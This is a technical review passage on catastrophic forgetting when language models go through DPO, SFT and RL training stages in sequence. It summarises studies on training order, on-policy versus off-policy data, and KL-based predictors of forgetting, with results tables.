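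The compromise between preference learning and supervised fine-tuning can be measured by a weighted average of their losses, $\lambda f_{\mathrm{DPO}} + (1-\lambda) f_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the preference data count. A theorem shows that when a model goes through DPO and then SFT, for the same large number of steps, there are datasets for which the weighted loss stays above its minimum by an amount that does not shrink as both stages get longer. Most developers use the opposite order in initial training, but DPO followed by SFT occurs when someone fine-tunes an aligned model for a new task.

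The proof consists of constructing one such pair of datasets. The model has a single adjustable number $\theta$ and two prompts with two possible answers each. The features of the answers are such that

$$\pi_\theta(\text{chosen} \mid x_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\theta/2}}, \qquad \pi_\theta(\text{target} \mid x_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta/2}}.$$

The DPO loss therefore falls as $\theta$ decreases, and the SFT loss falls as $\theta$ increases. Starting from zero, DPO pushes $\theta$ far below zero. By comparing the two sequences of steps, Fernando and colleagues show that, once training is long enough, SFT then raises $\theta$ by at least as much as DPO lowered it, so $\theta$ finishes at zero or above. When the two losses are weighted equally, their weighted sum is lowest at a negative $\theta$, and they calculate that it is more than 0.25 above that minimum for every $\theta$ from zero upwards.

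The theorem shows that sequential training can fail, not that it usually does. Its example has only one adjustable parameter, so any gain on one prompt is a loss on the other. A real model has billions of weights and can often do well on both. The proof also assumes that the features are bounded and that the model is a softmax over fixed features, which is exactly true of a language model only when training changes the last layer alone. The SFT stage in the theorem doesn't penalize moving away from the aligned model or replay preference data, so nothing in it would preserve the results of the first stage. Fernando and colleagues argue that a KL penalty could not fully prevent forgetting when the two datasets differ, but this theorem does not prove it.

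The researchers looked for conflict in the real datasets they used. Most prompts in the preference data were only moderately similar to their nearest match in the SFT data, and mainly in sentence structure. Some similar prompts had quite different desired answers, which may indicate conflicting labels, but the researchers describe this evidence as inconclusive.

Training on the two objectives together avoids the problem, but computing both losses at every step takes more time and memory. Fernando and colleagues propose two methods that use less of both. At each step, ALRIGHT does a DPO update with probability $\lambda$ and an SFT update otherwise. Under the same assumptions, they prove that its distance from the best compromise shrinks at least as fast as $\log T / \sqrt{T}$, up to a constant factor, where $T$ is the number of steps. MAXRIGHT updates whichever objective is further from its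 own optimum after weighting, which requires first training a separate model on each objective to estimate that optimum. In practice, it compares these distances only every ten steps. When it compared them every thousand steps, it swung back and forth between the objectives.

The main experiment used Llama-3-8B, with SFT data written by GPT-4 and preference pairs from people. Fernando and colleagues measured knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, and answer quality by how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to a baseline answer. "Mix" stands for computing both losses at every step. Each cell gives the MMLU score and then the win rate:

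| | Mostly SFT ($\lambda = 0.25$) | Equal ($\lambda = 0.5$) | Mostly DPO ($\lambda = 0.75$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2%, 57.2% | 72.8%, 65.6% | 72.7%, 59.4% |
| Mix | 73.5%, 81.9% | 73.4%, 84.2% | 72.3%, 88.4% |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7%, 88.3% | 72.7%, 85.8% | 75.5%, 87.3% |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4%, 86.6% | 73.4%, 86.1% | 74.2%, 83.8% |

The paper's headline gains of up to 3 percentage points on MMLU and 31 in win rate come from ALRIGHT's best settings. The MMLU differences are small and vary in direction, with ALRIGHT slightly behind sequential training at equal weights and MAXRIGHT behind it when SFT has the larger share. The win rates are much stronger evidence, since all three joint methods beat sequential training by at least 18 points in every column. Simple mixing achieves most of that gain, so the benefit seems to come from training on both kinds of data throughout. Alternation mainly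 saves computation, since mixing took up to 58% longer than sequential training.

The sequential runs in this experiment used SFT first and DPO second, the reverse of the order in the theorem. Forgetting should therefore have affected what the model learned from SFT, but the large loss appeared when the judge compared answers to prompts from the preference data. Perhaps the DPO stage weakened the fluent style of the GPT-4 answers, which the judge would have preferred, or perhaps the model learned the preferences less well under sequential training. The win rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

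Fernando and colleagues found more direct evidence of forgetting in a smaller model, Pythia-1B, which they trained with DPO and SFT in both orders while tracking both losses. With DPO first, the preference loss rose again during SFT, and the final model favoured the SFT objective even after five passes over the preference data and only one over the SFT data. With SFT first, the sequential model did better on the preference objective and worse on the SFT one. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists joint training as one of several remedies for such forgetting, alongside averaging the weights of the models before and after preference training. Joint training needs both datasets at once, but a developer who updates a deployed model does not yet have the next batch of feedback.

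## Experiments that train on one preference objective after another

Developers of a deployed model have to train on preference datasets in the order they arrive. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured how a second stage of DPO affects the preferences a model learned in the first. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and trained it on four pairs of objectives, one objective per stage, in both orders.

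### Two stages of DPO in both orders

The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes fewer computing resources than changing all of a model's weights. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns a correction to it, so the model computes with $W + sBA$, where $s$ is a fixed scale and $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At the rank of 32 that Bhandari and colleagues chose, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 262,000. The corrections to all the adapted matrices form an adapter, which here had 84 million adjustable numbers, about 1% of the model. The second stage continued training the adapter from the first.

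HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has separate sets of pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness. The two sets share few prompts and no pair has opposite labels in them, so any conflict comes from the different kinds of answer they reward. PKU-SafeRLHF covers the same two objectives, but many of its harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, which gives a much stronger training signal. Bhandari and colleagues built the other two settings from datasets that rate answers on separate attributes. They used verbosity and coherence from HelpSteer2, and instruction following and honesty from UltraFeedback. They chose the UltraFeedback objectives because these should support each other. All the pairs are off-policy.

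Each stage used the model it started from as its DPO reference, as a developer updating last month's model would. Evaluation always used the original Llama model as the reference, so the margins from the two stages are comparable. Besides the average reward margin, Bhandari and colleagues report a relative accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs for which the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer is wider than in the original model. It starts at 50% by definition. It differs from the share of pairs on which the model favours the chosen answer, because the original model may already have favoured it.

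The table follows the objective that came first:

| Dataset and order | Margin after stage 1 | Margin after stage 2 | Accuracy after stage 1 | Accuracy after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.731 | 0.228 | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.925 | 0.707 | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 | 3.776 | 86.1% | 80.1% |
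| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 | 0.720 | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | 14.071 | 16.930 | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.622 | 1.230 | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback: instruction following, then honesty | 8.195 | 15.114 | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instruction following | 5.331 | 13.114 | 82.4% | 84.1% |

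On HH-RLHF, the second stage undid part of the first in both orders. With $\beta$ at 0.3, these margins mean that helpfulness training raised the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one to about 11 times their value in the original model (geometric average over pairs). Harmlessness training then lowered them to about twice the original value. In the other order, the factor for harmlessness fell from 22 to 11. Some of the earlier preference survived each time, so Bhandari and colleagues call this forgetting partial rather than catastrophic.

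On UltraFeedback, by contrast, the first objective made large gains during the second stage in both orders. Training on instruction following alone raised the honesty margin to 7.471, not far below the instruction-following margin of 8.195. The two sets of pairs evidently teach much the same thing, so the second stage was similar to continuing the first. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness margin also rose during helpfulness training. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the harmlessness signal. The helpful answers in that dataset are also mostly benign, so training on them put little pressure on the model to become less safe.

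### Forgotten preferences and opposing rewards

A fall in an earlier margin doesn't have to mean that the model has forgotten anything. In the ideal case of exact solutions and moving references, the rewards of successive rounds simply add up. Harmlessness pairs would then change the helpfulness margin by the same amount whether or not the model had learned helpfulness first. Bhandari and colleagues tested each model on both objectives after stage 1 as well as stage 2. They do not make this comparison, but their figures allow it:

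| Margin measured | Training applied | Change if applied to the original model | Change if applied after the measured objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | Harmlessness | −0.508 | −0.503 |
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | Helpfulness | −0.362 | −0.218 |
| Verbosity | Coherence | −0.363 | −0.273 |
| Coherence | Verbosity | −0.005 | −0.205 |
| Harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Helpfulness | +1.318 | +2.859 |
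| Helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Harmlessness | +0.761 | +0.608 |
| Instruction following | Honesty | +6.152 | +6.919 |
| Honesty | Instruction following | +7.471 | +7.783 |

The largest loss in the experiment was in helpfulness on HH-RLHF, which fell by 0.503. Harmlessness training lowered helpfulness by almost exactly as much in a model that had never had any helpfulness training. The two training orders also end with similar scores, with helpfulness at 0.283 or 0.228 and harmlessness at 0.707 or 0.609. So most of this drop seems to come from the second set of pairs rewarding answers that the first set penalised. Protecting the old weights would not resolve such a conflict, and the developer would have to decide how much of each objective to keep.

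Coherence is the exception. Verbosity training did not change the original model's coherence margin, but it reduced the margin by 0.205 after the model had learned coherence. This is the pattern expected of forgetting in the strict sense, because the later pairs did not directly conflict with the earlier ones. However, the loss is modest, and this single result comes from 422 held-out pairs and one random seed.

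### Which pairs change

In one row of the first table, the two measures move in opposite directions. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the helpfulness margin doubled while accuracy fell by ten points. The average margin can rise while accuracy falls if some pairs gain a lot. Suppose seven of ten pairs have a margin of 1 and three have −0.3, for an average of 0.61 and an accuracy of 70%. If six pairs then have a margin of 3 and four have −1.4, the average rises to 1.24 and accuracy falls to 60%. Bhandari and colleagues treat the drop in accuracy as the better evidence here and count it as a loss of helpfulness.

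To see such changes directly, they followed individual pairs. For each pair they computed

$$m = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{|y_r|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. This margin uses no reference model, and dividing by length stops long answers from dominating. When harmlessness followed helpfulness on HH-RLHF, only 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs improved. On PKU-SafeRLHF, 71.8% of the harmlessness pairs improved during helpfulness training, and on UltraFeedback about 80% of the earlier pairs did in either order.

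They then sorted the pairs by their margin after stage 1 and divided them into quarters. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training left the average margin of the lowest quarter of helpfulness pairs unchanged and reduced that of the highest quarter by 0.093 per token, so the margin fell most where the model had been most confident. On UltraFeedback, the highest quarter gained the most, between 0.8 and 1.03 per token depending on the order of the objectives, compared with 0.11 or less for the lowest quarter.

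The HH-RLHF pattern calls for caution, since a pair may be in the top quarter partly because the first stage happened to push it unusually far. Almost any further training could then bring it back towards the rest. A control run whose second stage used unrelated preference data would show how much of the decline this explains. The result also depends on the measure. When training on coherence followed training on verbosity, the reward margin and the accuracy for verbosity both fell, yet 60.9% of the verbosity pairs improved on the per-token margin. Answers in verbosity pairs tend to differ in length, so summing token log-probabilities can give a different result from averaging them.

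### What the near-orthogonal gradients rule out

One explanation for the losses is that the second objective pushes the weights in the opposite direction to the first. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the two losses, a small step of size $\eta$ on the second objective changes the first loss by approximately

$$-\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2 = -\eta\,\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|\cos\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between them. A cosine near −1 means direct opposition, and a cosine near zero means that the gradients are close to orthogonal (at right angles). Bhandari and colleagues computed it at five to eight points in every second stage, comparing the live gradient with one from a fixed batch of first-objective pairs. All eight averages were between −0.007 and +0.028.

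These measurements rule out little more than the simplest explanation, that each step directly opposes the earlier objective. In the two UltraFeedback runs, the cosines were +0.004 and −0.001, even though the second stage greatly improved the first objective. A measurement that misses an improvement that large could also miss harm. One likely reason is that gradients from small batches are noisy. With 84 million dimensions, the noise from two different batches is almost always close to orthogonal, which can pull the measured cosine towards zero even when the gradients over the full datasets agree. Comparing two batches from the same objective would show how high the cosine can get in practice.

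Bhandari and colleagues also found that the adapter's movement in stage 2 was orthogonal to the adapter as it stood after stage 1. This is weaker evidence than it looks. The software library they used normally starts $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero. For an adapter of this shape, those random values alone have a length (the square root of the sum of their squares) of about 48.9, and the adapters after stage 1 had lengths between 48.8 and 49.4. If the experiment used the usual starting values, the stage 1 adapter mostly points in a random direction unrelated to the first objective. A more useful test would compare the movement in stage 2 with the movement in stage 1.

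Bhandari and colleagues prefer indirect explanations, such as general drift, a difference in strength between the two signals, or the absence of the earlier data from the second stage. They call the evidence suggestive because it covers only the adapter's parameters. The study also uses only one 8-billion-parameter model, one random seed and one value of $\beta$, and changing all the weights might cause more forgetting or less. Most importantly, they only scored answers already in the datasets and never had the models write any. Because of likelihood displacement, even a large margin does not show what the model would write.

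### Effects on abilities and instructions

Other studies have the models generate answers to test what they can still do. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven instruction-tuned models, the largest with 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data mixed with general data, and compared each with its original version on 30 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover knowledge and reasoning, default behavior such as answer length, and practical skills such as using tools and keeping to a format. SFT changed the models most. DPO alone had milder effects, and DPO after SFT restored some of what the models had lost during SFT.

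A narrower set of tests would have missed much of the damage. After training on legal data, one 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly better on standard tests of knowledge and instruction following, but its score for stability across languages fell by 16.4%. Thede and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's size and how much it forgot. Their comparison of DPO with SFT is imperfect because the two methods used different data mixtures, but the DPO mixture was about twice as large, so a smaller dataset does not explain DPO's milder effect.

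DPO also helped repair damage from SFT in *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which adapted two open Qwen models to Cantonese. One has 8 billion parameters. The other, 30B-A3B, has 30 billion and uses about 3 billion for each token. Cheng and colleagues wanted the models to reason in Cantonese before answering, but SFT on the little Cantonese reasoning data available damaged them. The smaller model often left its reasoning blank, and the larger one got stuck in loops. Cheng and colleagues then applied DPO, followed by online RL with automatically checked rewards. The table gives average scores on a benchmark of Cantonese and Hong Kong knowledge.

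| | 8B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 69.51 | 74.36 |
| After SFT | 48.99 | 61.90 |
| After DPO | 59.18 | 64.17 |
| After online RL | 62.80 | 73.16 |

The gains from DPO probably reflect recovered access to existing knowledge more than new knowledge. For the larger model, nearly all of the gain came from one group of questions in English. Over the whole benchmark, the share of its answers that hit the length limit fell from 24.9% to 12.5%, and an unfinished answer gets no credit even if the model knows it. The smaller model improved in every category once it was writing out its reasoning again, but it recovered only half of what it had lost in SFT.

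The same DPO stage also taught the models to ignore the benchmark's instruction to answer with only the letter of the correct option. The share of answers that were a bare letter fell from 99% before SFT to 70% after SFT and 10% after DPO (Cheng and colleagues do not say which model these figures describe). On a set of 84 questions about Hong Kong law, the 30B-A3B model's score fell from 89.29 to 77.38, and 29 of its answers did not begin with an option letter.

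The cause was how Cheng and colleagues selected the pairs. They sampled four answers to each prompt from the model itself and had another model score them. They required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one and gave no credit for following format instructions. The training worked as designed, and the habit it taught overrode the instruction. The pairs were on-policy at the start of training, but that did not protect against a bad rule for ranking the answers.

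Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, found a related fault in preference pairs whose two answers come from different sources. They first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model new facts by continued pre-training (more next-word prediction) on synthetic text about them. They then used DPO to make the model give those facts when asked, with a prepared correct answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The model's own answers were usually correct by this point, so most pairs contrasted two correct answers in different styles, and DPO suppressed the knowledge the model had just acquired.

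They measured this on AToKE, a benchmark about facts that change over time, such as which football club a player belongs to. After continued pre-training, the model correctly answered 89% of questions about the new facts and 88% of those about the old ones. Ordinary DPO reduced accuracy more on the new facts, to 62%, than on the old ones, to 86%. Overall accuracy also declined in two other base models.

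To fix this, they reversed the preference in pairs whose rejected answer was factually right, and gave the reversed pairs less weight so that the pushes towards the two styles cancelled out. If a third of the rejected answers are wrong, for example, each reversed pair counts half as much as an ordinary one. In a single run on AToKE, this raised overall accuracy from 0.885 after continued pre-training to 0.982. On a second benchmark, training for too long still lowered accuracy under both methods, by about six points from the best checkpoint at the higher learning rate.

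Yamamoto and Kawahara also checked for wider forgetting. On the second benchmark's model, the average score on six general tests fell by 0.071 across both kinds of training: 0.063 during continued pre-training and only 0.008 during their version of DPO. This is mild evidence that preference training causes little forgetting, but continued pre-training used about twenty times as much text as the new preference pairs contained, so it had far more opportunity to cause forgetting. About half of the pairs in the DPO stage were general preference data, added as replay, and Yamamoto and Kawahara did not test how much this helped.

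Instead of averages, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* reports flips on individual questions, for almost 30 combinations of model and training. It also corrects for guessing. If a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options, and the two models' guesses are independent, the expected share of right-to-wrong flips from luck alone is

$$\frac{(1-a_{\text{old}})(1-a_{\text{new}})}{k-1},$$

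where $a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ are the accuracies before and after training. If both models score 70% on questions with four options, and 10% of the questions flip from right to wrong, luck accounts for three points, which leaves 7%. The correction does not cover flips that come from sampling, and the models in this study sampled their answers.

On this measure, training a base model to follow instructions caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly of cultural and factual knowledge, and substantial gains in mathematics. Larger models tended to forget less. When models that already followed instructions went through further SFT or RL on reasoning, small datasets caused little forgetting or improvement, while large ones had mixed effects that no single factor explained. The study doesn't separate out DPO, so it doesn't show how much preference training contributes. It reports much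 less forgetting in widely used pipelines than laboratory studies of continual learning had suggested, possibly because the training sequences in those studies are harsher than the ones developers use.

### More than two rounds

Two stages are too few to show whether a loss levels off or keeps growing. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, ran more rounds, but they repeated one objective instead of moving on to a new one. They trained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to solve problems in mathematics, programming or common sense, starting with a round of SFT. Every later round used their variant of DPO. The latest model answered each training question 50 times, and they paired its correct answers with its incorrect ones, so the data were on-policy at the start of each of these rounds.

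Accuracy generally rose for the first few rounds, then levelled off or fell slightly after four or five. One of the models, Mistral-7B, improved from 61.8% to 71.0% at its best round on a test of school mathematics. Meanwhile, its sampled answers became more alike in wording and meaning, and its solutions used a narrower range of equations, among both correct and incorrect answers. Repeated SFT also reduced variety, and it reduced variety in meaning slightly more than DPO did.

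Wu and colleagues then gave the first model up to 64 attempts at each problem that it had failed and a later model had solved. It solved nearly all of them. They conclude that the training mostly taught the model to select answers it could already produce. The evidence is weak for the multiple-choice questions, because 64 guesses will almost certainly include the right option, but more convincing for mathematics, where a model can't easily guess the answer. This conclusion also fits the problem of coverage in on-policy data.

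They report a further decline that their measure does not quite establish. After DPO on school mathematics, Mistral improved on a separate algebra test, but the gap between the easiest and the hardest problems widened. Wu and colleagues read this as progress on easy problems at the expense of hard ones. Their measure of the gap is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on the easiest level} - \text{accuracy on the hardest level}}{\text{accuracy on the easiest level}}.$$

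If accuracy rises from 50% to 60% on the easiest problems and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, this ratio grows from 0.80 to 0.82, even though the model has improved on both. The model's answers also became less varied, which is better evidence that repeated rounds have a downside.

### Applying these results to a deployed model

The main strength of a two-stage experiment is control. Bhandari and colleagues know which pairs the second stage contained, and they ran each sequence in reverse, so they can attribute a change to the new data with some confidence. A company comparing two releases of its assistant usually can't, because other parts of the training will have changed too.

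Their figures also suggest a precaution that takes little compute. Before training version 8 of an assistant on new preference pairs, a developer could train a copy of the original model on those pairs alone and score it on the older objectives. In the HH-RLHF setting, this check would have predicted the loss of helpfulness almost exactly. It would have missed the loss of coherence, which appeared only in a model that had learned coherence first, so the developer would still need to test the updated model.

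The design is much less useful for predicting how severe forgetting will be after a year of updates. A second round of harmlessness training might push the remaining helpfulness margin below zero, or do very little because the model already separates the harmlessness pairs. Developers would probably also include some helpfulness data in every round. These experiments also used datasets fixed in advance, whereas each version of a deployed assistant affects which questions people ask next and which answers they compare.

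Finally, a change in margin doesn't measure how much a model's behaviour has changed. A fall from 0.731 to 0.228 might mean that users get noticeably worse help, or that two answers the model would never write have moved closer together in probability. A developer could find out which by having both versions of the model answer the same prompts and asking people to compare the answers.

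## Experiments comparing forgetting under on-policy and off-policy training

Bhandari and colleagues used only off-policy pairs, and Cheng and colleagues used only pairs sampled from the model itself, so neither experiment shows how much the source of the answers matters. Measuring that requires changing the source while keeping the prompts and the starting model the same. Most researchers who have tried this compared SFT with online RL, on questions whose answers a program can check. Only one of the studies in this section ran DPO on both kinds of pairs, so the conclusions about DPO are partly inferred.

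### Learning a new task with RL and with SFT

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on three new tasks: solving mathematics problems, answering chemistry questions and calling software tools. For each task, they trained some copies with SFT and others with GRPO on the same prompts. GRPO used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. The SFT answers were off-policy. DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry ones, and they kept only the correct answers. They also taught a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can, and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

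A method that barely changes a model will show little forgetting on any test of old abilities, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared the methods at equal performance on the new task. They trained dozens of models, varying the learning rate, batch size and other settings, and scored each one on the new task and on six older benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. They then plotted each method's Pareto frontier, the set of runs that no other run of that method beats on both scores.

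As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old tasks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss on the old ones. In chemistry and tool use, SFT did little harm at first and much more as the model approached high accuracy. When the researchers repeated the SFT runs on chemistry with larger models, of 7 and 14 billion parameters, the scores started higher but showed the same trade-off.

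A benchmark score can fall just because a model has learned a new answer format, so Shenfeld and colleagues also compared how the models internally represent random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means no change from the starting model, the RL model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

### KL divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whichever method had caused it. The best they found was

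$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the trained one. All the prompts come from the new task, so a developer could calculate this without any of the old data.

The best evidence for the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting comes from a three-layer network, a far simpler setting than a language model. The task was to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 6. The researchers first trained the network on this task and on recognising clothes, then continued with digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. Across about 500 results per method, a quadratic curve in the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), and the RL and SFT runs fell on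 the same curve. $R^2$ was 0.93 for KL in the opposite direction and at most 0.58 for measures of how far the weights or internal activations had moved. For the language models, $R^2$ with KL was lower, at 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attributed to noise in their estimates.

The digit task is useful because its perfect solutions can lie at very different distances from the starting network. For example, when shown an even digit, the starting network might give each of the five even labels a probability of 16% and each odd label 4%. A new network that always answers 0 for even digits is never wrong on them, and its KL divergence from the starting network (averaging over the new network's answers) is $\ln(1/0.16)$, about 1.83 nats. The divergence is 1.14 nats for a network that answers 0 or 4 with equal probability, and only 0.22 nats for one that spreads its answers evenly over all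 five even labels.

Shenfeld and colleagues used labels like the first two for ordinary SFT. For a third version, called the oracle, they calculated the perfect solution nearest to the starting network and ran SFT on labels drawn from it. The oracle version forgot less than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network also matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Neither set of labels came from the current network during training, so sampling from that network can't be the only way to avoid forgetting.

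With a reward of 0 or 1, the smallest change to the starting model that makes every answer correct is to drop the wrong answers and keep the right ones in their existing proportions. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient RL (the family that includes GRPO) converges to this solution under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. The proof also treats each update as a nearly complete fit to the reweighted answers. Real training takes small steps that reinforce common answers more than rare ones, so the more common of two correct answers tends to gain probability relative to the other. RL may therefore stay close to the starting model and still lose variety. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places this work under "implicit regularization", the usual term for a tendency to stay close to the starting model that the training objective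 doesn't explicitly require.

### Negative examples or fresh samples

GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that might explain why it forgets less. It trains on the model's own answers, and it pushes wrong answers down as well as right ones up. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these on the chemistry task by running all four combinations:

| | With negative examples | Without negative examples |
|---|---|---|
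| Answers from the current model | GRPO | 1–0 Reinforce |
| Answers from elsewhere | SimPO | SFT |

1–0 Reinforce samples from the current model and trains only on the correct answers. It preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO, which uses negative examples without on-policy sampling, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Both on-policy methods also reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. The reduced forgetting in this experiment therefore came from on-policy sampling rather than from negative examples.

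SimPO is a relative of DPO that has no reference model. In the version that Shenfeld and colleagues used, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-1\big).$$

The chosen answers were the same GPT-4o answers as in SFT, and the rejected ones were wrong answers from an outside model. On any single pair, SimPO's loss pushes the weights in the same direction as DPO's, since the reference model in DPO only scales the push. The methods differ in when the push weakens. SimPO's drops to 5% of its maximum once the chosen answer is 4 nats more likely than the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's drops that far only after the gap has grown by about 30 nats from its starting value, so for many pairs DPO keeps pushing for longer. But if the rejected answer starts out 100 nats more likely, as it can when it is much shorter, SimPO keeps pushing until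 the chosen answer is more likely, long after DPO's push has weakened.

The result implies that comparing good answers with bad ones, as DPO does, gives no protection against forgetting when neither comes from the model being trained. It does not show how much a model trained with DPO would forget, which depends on $\beta$, the choice of pairs and the learning rate. The SimPO runs used learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $9\times10^{-5}$, the same range as the SFT runs. The four conditions also leave out pairs that the starting model generated once, which developers commonly use for DPO.

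### Forward and reverse KL

A month later, a group at Princeton reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing* by a different route. They began with a puzzle about the two directions of KL divergence. Let $\pi^*$ be the ideal model for a task. Then, up to terms that training cannot affect,

$$\text{SFT minimises } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta), \qquad \text{RL with a KL penalty minimises } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*).$$

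The left-hand quantity is the forward KL and the right-hand one the reverse KL. (Shenfeld and colleagues also speak of forward KL, but they measure it from the starting model, whereas here it is measured from the ideal one.) The two penalise different mistakes. Forward KL grows large when the ideal model often gives an answer that the trained model almost never gives. Reverse KL grows large when the trained model often gives an answer that the ideal model would avoid. In this example, the ideal model gives answers A and B 49.5% of the time each and a bad answer C 1% of the time:

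| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Model 2 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.46 | 1.18 |

Forward KL favours Model 2, which covers both good answers but also produces many bad ones. Reverse KL favours Model 1, which concentrates on one good answer and mostly leaves out the other. By this reasoning, RL should forget more than SFT because it should replace old behaviour with new more readily.

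The Princeton researchers tested the reasoning on bell curves. The ideal distribution had a large bump at −3 for old knowledge and a smaller one at 3.5 for the new task. They measured learning and forgetting by how much the model's curve overlapped with each bump, on a scale from 0 to 1. The prediction held when the model was a single bump that started over the old knowledge. By the time its overlap with the new bump had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old one had dropped by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

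The result reversed when the model started with two bumps, one near the old knowledge and a spare one at 0.5. Forward KL training used samples from the new task, where the model had almost no probability. This stretched the spare bump towards them and took probability from the old bump, whose overlap fell by 0.12. Reverse KL training used the model's own samples, and it moved the spare bump to the new task while leaving the old one largely unchanged. The two-bump case is arguably the better analogy for a language model, which has many kinds of behaviour. However, it assumes that the model already has some behaviour near the new task, the same coverage condition that limits on-policy learning in general. When the researchers moved the new task further away, reverse KL training began to cause forgetting as well.

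### Ruling out the KL penalty and the advantage estimate

The experiments on real models used Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions from MMLU, or solving Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other two tasks, on harder mathematics and on two safety datasets. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated the training answers for SFT.

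GRPO differs from SFT in more than its source of data. It usually includes a KL penalty, and it multiplies each update by an advantage, the answer's reward relative to others in its group. Removing the KL penalty made little difference to forgetting except when Llama models learned instruction following. To test the advantage, the researchers used REINFORCE, an older algorithm without one. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the gain on the new task followed by the average change on the others, in percentage points:

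| | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | +25.2, −27.8 | +17.8, −7.7 | +18.4, −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1, −38.5 | +8.6, +0.1 | +14.6, +0.2 |
| Countdown | +25.5, −36.4 | +7.5, +0.8 | +60.4, +0.5 |

REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but forgot just as little, except on the instruction task. With rewards of 0 and 1, it only raises the probability of correct answers, so it amounts to the 1–0 Reinforce of Shenfeld and colleagues. The two groups agree that negative examples don't explain why old abilities are preserved.

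SFT also reduced the Llama model's conversational ability. After training on Countdown, its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 41.6% to 0.0% with SFT but was 42.0% with GRPO. A developer would notice such a collapse at once. However, SFT on a narrow puzzle is an unusually harsh update, and few companies would train a chat assistant on nothing else.

### How fresh the samples have to be

Of the methods in *Retaining by Doing*, Self-SFT is the closest to DPO with pairs generated once. The starting model answers each prompt five times, then trains for two passes on its correct answers. The table shows the average drop on other tasks for the two smallest models, with the KL divergence from the starting model in brackets. A negative drop is an improvement.

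| | Own answers, sampled once | 70B model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, instructions | 6.9 (52) | 26.2 (61) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama-1B, general knowledge | 34.6 (39) | 28.9 (48) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama-1B, Countdown | 25.3 (797) | 24.2 (1,255) | −0.6 (71) |
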